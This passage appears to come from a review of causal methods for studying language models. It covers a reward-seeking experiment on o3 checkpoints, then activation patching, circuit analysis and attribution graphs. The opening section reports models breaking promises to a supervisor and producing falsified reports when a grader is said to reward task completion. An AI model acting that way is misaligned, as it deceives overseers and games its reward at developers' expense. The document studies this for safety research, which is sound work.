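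Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them experimentally. They took four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and a developer that prefers another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of outputs in style f, the measure is

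R(grader prefers f, developer does not) − R(developer prefers f, grader does not).

A positive value means that the model favours the grader's preference. Describing only that preference would not have worked, because a model might infer that users want the same style and adopt it to please them. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the documents might simply remind the model of the style.

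The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, the developer, users and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, which is evidence against later checkpoints just being better at learning from documents.

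In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
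|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test designed to elicit falsified reports gave a similar pattern. The percentages come from about 300 responses per copy, so their margins of error do not include variation between repeated fine-tunings.

Fine-tuning also made both copies of the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than the checkpoint itself, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing one copy with the original would have mixed this side effect with the effect of the grader's supposed preference. Comparing the two copies largely avoids this problem because both were trained on documents about the same subject.

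### From the copy to the original

Conclusions about an original model from experiments on a substitute follow this argument:

1. The treatment has an effect in the copy.
2. The copy resembles the original in the respects that matter for this effect.
3. So the treatment would have a similar effect in the original.

Controls and repeated runs can establish the effect in the copy, but not that the copy resembles the original model. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume their fine-tuning changed only the intended beliefs. They support this assumption by testing the method on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. On one set of tasks, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method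 did less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. They did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated prompts, which would have checked for side effects more directly.

How well a copy can stand in for a model depends on the question. If a company wants to know what fine-tuning on a certain dataset would do to its model, a copy of that model is an almost perfect stand-in. The copy is much less informative about the effect of similar data during pre-training, when the model was less developed and the data were scattered among billions of other texts. Experiments on a small model may reliably predict which dataset is better, but not whether the large model will be able to reason. Even a faithful copy of one model does not represent all models. The four o3 checkpoints came from a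 single run, so they are evidence about that run but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning generally makes models side with graders.

Even when the resemblance holds, the argument shows that a treatment can cause a behaviour, not that it did so in a particular model. Suppose that a released chatbot turns out to be malicious, and its training data included insecure code. The experiments make the code a plausible cause. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that bad medical advice or a badly designed grader can produce the same behaviour. If the data also contained enough bad advice, the chatbot might have been malicious without the code. They also found that the effect depends on the share of bad examples in the data, and that fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples afterwards removed it. So the code may have been too small a share of the data to matter, or later training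 may have undone its effect.

The most direct way to test whether the code caused the behaviour is to return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on the code, then continue training several copies with it and several without. If nearly all the copies trained with the code become malicious and almost none of the others do, the code is very likely the cause. If both groups become malicious equally often, something else in the training is probably responsible.

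## What does changing an internal activation show?

A researcher can test what a component does inside a finished model, without further training, by running the same prompt with and without a change to one activation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that Holland's fundamental problem does not arise here, because every prompt can go through both conditions.

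The comparison supports only a narrow claim, though. Joshi and colleagues describe the result as the effect of an edit on one measure of the output over one set of prompts. The researcher still has to justify the choice of edit, measure and prompts.

### Ways to change an activation

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates the lists layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The heads and the neurons add their output to the lists, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's list after the final layer.

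A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this the clean prompt. In a corrupted version, three unrelated names replace the originals, so no name is the obvious answer. The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities.

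| Intervention | New value of the activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Whether the behaviour needs the component's output, compared with no output |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of reference prompts | Whether the behaviour needs the information that varies between those prompts |
| Resampling ablation | Its value on another prompt, chosen at random | Whether the behaviour needs this prompt's value, compared with another realistic one |
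| Patching corrupted into clean | Its value on the corrupted prompt | Whether the behaviour needs the information that the corruption removed |
| Patching clean into corrupted | Its value on the clean prompt | Whether this component's information is sufficient to restore the behaviour |
| Steering | Its original value plus a chosen vector | Whether a push in that direction is sufficient to change the output |

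In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant, but it also keeps whatever else the reference prompts have in common. If they had averaged over sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which one name always occurs twice, the average would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

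An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a component outputs +2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, its mean is 0, which no prompt produces. Resampling avoids this but brings in information from the other prompt. The score may then drop because the wrong information was added as well as because the right information was lost.

Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 4.
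2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 0.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved value. Suppose the logit difference is now 3.

The patch closed three quarters of the gap. In the reverse test, the researcher saves activations from the corrupted run and puts one into the clean run.

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run can give the opposite answer to patching a corrupted activation into a clean run. Suppose two components each carry the name "Mary" in the clean run. If the output needs both, patching one into the corrupted run restores nothing, while corrupting one in the clean run destroys the behaviour, because each is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough, patching one restores the behaviour and corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who only ablated components one at a time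 would conclude that neither matters.

Both answers also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. If both prompts are in English, a component that detects English has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing even if the behaviour depends on it. If patching a component restores the right answer, that component is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share.

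Steering needs no second prompt at test time. The researcher adds αv to an activation, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. One way to find v is to subtract a model's average activation on requests it answers from its average on requests it refuses. If adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, it is sufficient for refusal at that strength. This doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to refuse, and a large α can push activations far outside their normal range. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a classifier could accurately detect a concept from the activations, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

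Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later layers. To isolate a single route, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures how one head affects a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the output:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered one, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value on the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. The blocks of neurons recompute as usual.
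3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver set to that value, and let everything after it recompute.

Any change in the score then comes from routes between the sender and the receiver that do not pass through another head.

### Direct and indirect effects

Path patching separates direct effects from indirect ones. Epidemiologists make the same distinction in mediation analysis. In an example that Vig and colleagues take from Pearl, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease being treated. The drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a network, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a component.

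Let x₀ be the original prompt and x₁ the changed one. Write z(x) for the component's value on prompt x, and y(x, z) for the output when the model runs on x with the component set to z. Then

total effect = y(x₁, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀))

direct effect = y(x₁, z(x₀)) − y(x₀, z(x₀))

indirect effect = y(x₀, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀)).

To find the natural direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but holds the component at its old value. To find the natural indirect effect, they keep the prompt and give the component the value it would have had on the changed prompt. This second procedure is activation patching. In the drug example, y(x₁, z(x₀)) is the health of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Nobody can observe this, so epidemiologists need strong assumptions to estimate it, whereas a researcher can measure the equivalent for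 a network with one extra run.

It is tempting to expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but they need not. Suppose that the four possible runs give these outputs:

| | Component at its original value | Component at its changed value |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Changed prompt | 3 | 8 |

The total effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The direct effect is 3 − 1 = 2 and the indirect effect is 2 − 1 = 1. The remaining 4 is an interaction, since changing the component adds 1 to the output on the original prompt but 5 on the changed prompt. A researcher who patches the changed value into the original run would attribute a seventh of the total effect to the component, while one who patches the original value into the changed run would attribute five sevenths. Both are correct, because the first measures the component's effect on the original prompt and the second measures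 its effect on the changed prompt. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the component makes the same difference on both prompts, a condition statisticians call no interaction.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They built 2,873 prompts from 17 templates and 169 professions, such as "The nurse said that". Their outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect was the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights,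 but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so training must have produced nearly all of the effect.

One experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "she" changed to "he". The outcome was whether the model's continuation fit the nurse or the farmer. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling the contributions of others.

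The heads acted almost independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by at most about 11%. The separate effects of individual neurons, by contrast, added up to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap may be due to the use of ratios. If ten neurons each doubled the ratio, each would have an effect of 1 and the sum would be 10, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1,024, for an effect of 1,023. On a logarithmic scale, the same ten neurons would show no interaction.

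The choice of prompts also affected the size of the measured effect. For the main analysis of attention heads, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest total effects. This raised the average total effect in GPT-2 small from 0.115 to 0.249. Filtering makes an effect easier to locate, but the result describes only sentences already known to show it.

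### The indirect-object circuit

Vig and colleagues measured how much components contribute to a behaviour, while Wang and colleagues tried to explain how components work together to produce one. They used the sentences about Mary and John to look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out the task. In GPT-2 small, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name a higher probability in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

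They worked backwards from the output with path patching. Three heads in the last layers had strong positive effects on the logit difference. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John", and those four depend on heads that detect the repetition. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In outline, it finds the names, rules out any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

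Wang and colleagues then tested what information the four middle heads pass on by patching in their outputs from altered sentences. Reversing both the identity and the position of the repeated name changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the position reduced the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the identity reduced it to 1.77. The heads evidently pass on both, but position has the larger effect. This is much better evidence about what the heads do than an ablation would have been, because the output changed in the specific way the explanation implies.

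Ablation nearly hid the importance of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this. In the terms used above, the name movers have a large direct effect on the output, although they are hardly necessary for the behaviour.

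This discovery led them to set three standards for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. Theirs kept 87% of the logit difference.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two with similar scores. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full score.
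- **Minimality:** every head should matter in at least some conditions. Each one changed the score by at least 1% of its original value once they had removed suitable other heads.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did at least as well on it, but Wang and colleagues exposed that circuit's flaws by removing random sets of heads. They also ablated only attention heads, leaving the blocks of neurons in place. The model could not do the task when all of those blocks after the first layer were removed, so the 26 heads are not sufficient on their own.

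Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the correct name, Mary, should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. With a similar sentence about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

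### Testing a graph drawn from a substitute model

Nobody can examine every neuron of a modern chatbot in this way. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore generate hypotheses with a substitute model, then test them on the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) started from the view that single neurons tend to mix unrelated concepts, though other researchers have since challenged this. They trained a substitute for the blocks of neurons that uses units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

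For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original and add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly. Because the procedure forces this match, it is not evidence that both models reach the output by the same steps.

A program uses the corrected substitute to compute an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the output on that prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

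Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph had a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They tested the two-step route in the original model:

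1. They suppressed the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
2. They suppressed the features for naming a capital. The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
3. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

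The swap is the strongest of these results. Suppressing features could produce a wrong answer just by disrupting the model, but disruption is very unlikely to produce the capital of the chosen state. The researchers had also fixed the labels and groups before measuring effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the same route.

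In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote that line. Suppressing them there and activating features for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

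Interventions do not always give the result that a simple explanation predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route in the model that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that there are separate routes, but not a precise account of how the model computes the last digit.

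Some of the tests are also not fully independent of the graph. During an intervention, the researchers hold the blocks of neurons in a range of layers at the values that the graph implies, so effects on features within that range are guaranteed to agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. But in a set of experiments on acronyms, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which tends to exaggerate the effect's size.

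Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful but imperfect guide to real effects. Making the same change in the corrected substitute and the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Long chains of features therefore need more direct testing than short ones.

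The published cases are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also took attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why a model had moved information from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

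Other groups can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing the graphs on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

Two Anthropic publications from 2026 continue to combine features with interventions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its outputs. *Circuits Updates* reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could use the connections to choose which features to test.

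### What a circuit claim assumes

A researcher has to make further assumptions to conclude from such experiments that a circuit produces a behaviour. Lin and Liu name three and criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating them. Wang and colleagues did leave the assumptions unstated, but they examined one of them with the completeness test and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

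Treating a circuit as a complete explanation of a behaviour assumes that it includes every route by which the prompt affects that behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still leave out a second route that has the same effect. Testing every combination of heads is the only sure way to find such a route, but 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, so researchers have to sample them or search for ones that reveal a missing route. A search limited to attention heads can also miss routes through other components, such as the blocks of neurons in GPT-2.

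Circuit claims also assume that the intervention does not activate a normally dormant route. The backup name movers are such a route, and they led an ablation to understate the importance of the heads it removed. Patching or steering can cause the opposite error by activating a route that plays no part in normal processing, so that a component seems to control a behaviour it usually has nothing to do with. Researchers have documented cases of this. Path patching helps because it freezes the other heads, but it cannot show how those heads would have responded if not frozen.

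The last assumption is that the measure captures the behaviour of interest. The logit difference compares only two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and a logit difference of 3.56 would put the wrong name at about 1.4%. If an ablation cut both probabilities to a tenth, to 4.9% and 0.14%, the logit difference would not change, but the model would almost always say something else. A circuit that explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may therefore not explain why it says "Mary". The measure and the prompts also affect how capable the model appears without any intervention. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on its own version of the task, whereas Wang and colleagues found the right name ahead of the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

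## When does an internal intervention mislead?

A falling barometer often comes before a storm but does not cause it. Low air pressure causes both. To test the barometer's effect, a researcher should move the needle by hand and leave the air pressure alone. In the philosopher James Woodward's account, an ideal intervention changes the target, here the needle, and affects the outcome only through the target. Lowering the air pressure would fail the second condition, because it could cause the storm regardless of the needle's position.

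Overwriting an activation meets both conditions for the numbers themselves, because the researcher sets them exactly and any effect on the output has to pass through them. It may not meet them for the intended target, which is usually something the numbers are thought to represent, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. The edit may change other things as well, or alter the output by a route that the network never normally uses. Even an ideal intervention is easy to misread when other components respond to it or would have produced the same output anyway.

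### Activations the network never produces

Copying an activation from another prompt avoids the unnatural zeros and averages of some ablations, but it may still create a combination of activations that the network never produces. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point (x, y), always lie within 1 unit of the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, but taking x from the first and y from the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 units from the origin.

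Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that some combination of values from different natural activations falls outside the natural range, unless that range is a box whose sides align with the edited coordinates. They also examined three common kinds of edit in language models, and all three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

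A small network from the same paper demonstrates the danger. It sorts lists of four numbers (a, b, c, d) into classes A and B using three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network predicts class A. The edit is meant to turn B into A by adding the average A list minus the average B list, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

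| List | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the edit, the network puts both B lists in class A, but the result for the first list is misleading. That list gets its whole score from unit 3, which no natural list activates, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

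An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context can lead to a third class, C. On natural inputs, the signal must be at least 1 for this to happen, but after the edit a signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only with weak signals would miss this side effect.

Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, v changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues add that such an edit is safe for conclusions about the layer as a whole but not for conclusions about its individual weights.

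Listing the units that are active only after the edit is enough to catch the problem in the small network. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In their example, this silences unit 3 and the total falls to zero. The test is not fully decisive, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A lists. The network never produces that list either, and does not put it in class A.

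For large networks, one study tried to prevent the problem by penalising unnatural activations during the search for a direction to edit. In a model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful. According to the study, this lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but does not eliminate it. Strong edits are especially suspect, and the study cites experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, some of which multiplied features by as much as 15.

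### Compensation after an ablation

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had given GPT-2 its backup name movers, which took over after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. That model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

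One study measured the importance of each layer in a language model in two ways, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It measured the direct effect by converting the layer's own output into logits, and the total effect by replacing that output with its value on other prompts. Replacing a layer's output should do at least as much damage as its direct effect suggests, since it may also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less.

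In the examples traced, ablating the attention heads in one layer made the heads in a later layer contribute more to the model's preferred token. Later blocks of neurons, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. To take invented numbers, suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit. When it is removed, a later layer adds an extra 1.1 and the blocks of neurons subtract 0.5 less, so the logit falls by only 0.4. The intervention meets Woodward's conditions, since the compensation is itself a result of changing the target, and 0.4 is the correct effect of removing the layer. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the layer does little, because it contributes 2.0 when present.

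More recent work suggests that layers also counteract one another without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to a model's running list of numbers. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, especially in the first two thirds of the network. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 unrelated. In one model, OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

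A negative similarity between neighbouring layers could have come from a confounder, such as an earlier layer that influences both. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled one layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. As the contribution grew, the next layer's opposition to it increased roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often added something in the same direction, as if to replace it. They acknowledge that removal puts the network in an unnatural state and may trigger a separate repair mechanism. A separate mechanism seems likely, because GPT-2 has backup heads but showed no systematic correction between neighbouring layers.

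A layer's direct effect can overstate its importance, just as an ablation can understate it, because later layers can cancel part of what the layer adds. If a layer adds 2.0 to a logit and the next one routinely removes 0.8, only 1.2 remains. This cancellation may also explain why steering sometimes requires amplifying a feature to ten times its highest natural value, although Patrawala and colleagues did not test this.

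Researchers can detect compensation by recording every later layer's contribution before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. If a later layer contributes more after the component is removed, the drop in the model's score understates how much the component was contributing.

### Two sufficient causes

An ablation can miss a cause even without compensation, in which one component becomes more active after another is removed. This can happen when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that each of two causes would have been enough to produce it alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If we judge each throw by what would have happened without it, we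 get the odd answer that neither broke the bottle.

A network has the same structure if two components feed into an OR gate, which is on whenever at least one input is on.

| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | On | On |
| Component 1 removed | Off | On | On |
| Component 2 removed | On | Off | On |
| Both removed | Off | Off | Off |

Removing one component at a time changes nothing, so a search that works this way would leave both out of the circuit.

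The problem also arises when two components only approximate an OR gate. Suppose either component alone would raise a later neuron's activation to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.95. Removing one lowers the activation by only 0.05, which could easily fall below the threshold for including a component in a circuit.

It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that redundancy was common and backup components were well documented, but that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually have effects that add up, in which case removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 study of OR gates and AND gates (which need both inputs on) as further evidence that combined effects are hard to enumerate.

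Removing components in pairs would reveal the gate in the table, but a large network has too many combinations to test them all. Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them, which requires fewer tests. This reveals components that are sufficient but not necessary, as does patching a clean activation into a corrupted run.

Mueller also notes that the first event in a chain of causes may not cause the last. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives by ducking. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, because without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, feature A in a network may affect feature B, and B the output, although A has no overall effect on the output. Testing each link separately cannot reveal this, so the researcher also has to change A and measure the output.

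### Patching a dormant direction

Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction across several activations rather than to a single activation. Researchers can patch such a direction by replacing only the part of an activation vector that lies along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a patch may succeed even when the network does not use the direction.

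Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It first computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results. The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The third number carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

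Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third number. The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0).

| Run | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third number patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
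| Input 1, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for input 5, but the patch along v leaves the number that carries the signal unchanged. It uses the variation in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one. If the target is the network's own copy of the input, this patch breaks both of Woodward's conditions, because it doesn't change the target and it changes the output by another route.

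Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that represents which name came first by optimising a direction until patching along it changed the output as intended. They searched in the eighth layer's block of neurons, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little, and in the main list of numbers that all layers add to. A drop of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

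| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons in the block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the main list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole main list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of a direction in the neurons cannot affect the output by itself, because the block's final matrix cancels it. Removing it should therefore barely reduce the effect of a direction that the model uses. Doing so eliminated most of the effect for the direction in the neurons but very little for the direction in the main list. Patching all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name, which is hard to reconcile with the neurons carrying the information about position.

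In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had developed the search method. They argue that activations naturally vary in disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. In the small network, they apply the same check to the direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out the number that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

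That calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than unit length. Makelov and colleagues rescale directions to length 1 before patching, which makes the output 5, so the right direction passes. But v also passes, because only one direction in the network affects its output, and both v and the right direction reduce to it. The small network is therefore a poor test of the check, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the difference between the good and bad directions in this network is artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the directions' roles. They argue that this is not possible in a real model, because the rotation would have to mix separate components.

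Wu and colleagues also reply to the evidence from real models, pointing out that the direction in the neurons changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage drop in logit difference can reflect a small change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components usually share a task, so three with effects of this size could change the answer. The two groups agree on the facts, and Wu and colleagues obtained similar results in both places when they repeated the search. By either account, GPT-2 does not keep track of name order in these neurons.

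The most useful check is to patch the whole component separately and compare its effect with the direction's. If the direction has a large effect and the component has none, the patch has probably separated two parts that normally cancel or never act. Finding a direction that scores well is weak evidence by itself, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after giving the block random weights.

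### Finding a fact and editing it

To support a claim that a model stores a fact in a particular place, researchers often edit that place and show that the model's answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which made the model lose the answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that alters one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit as

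(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of it.

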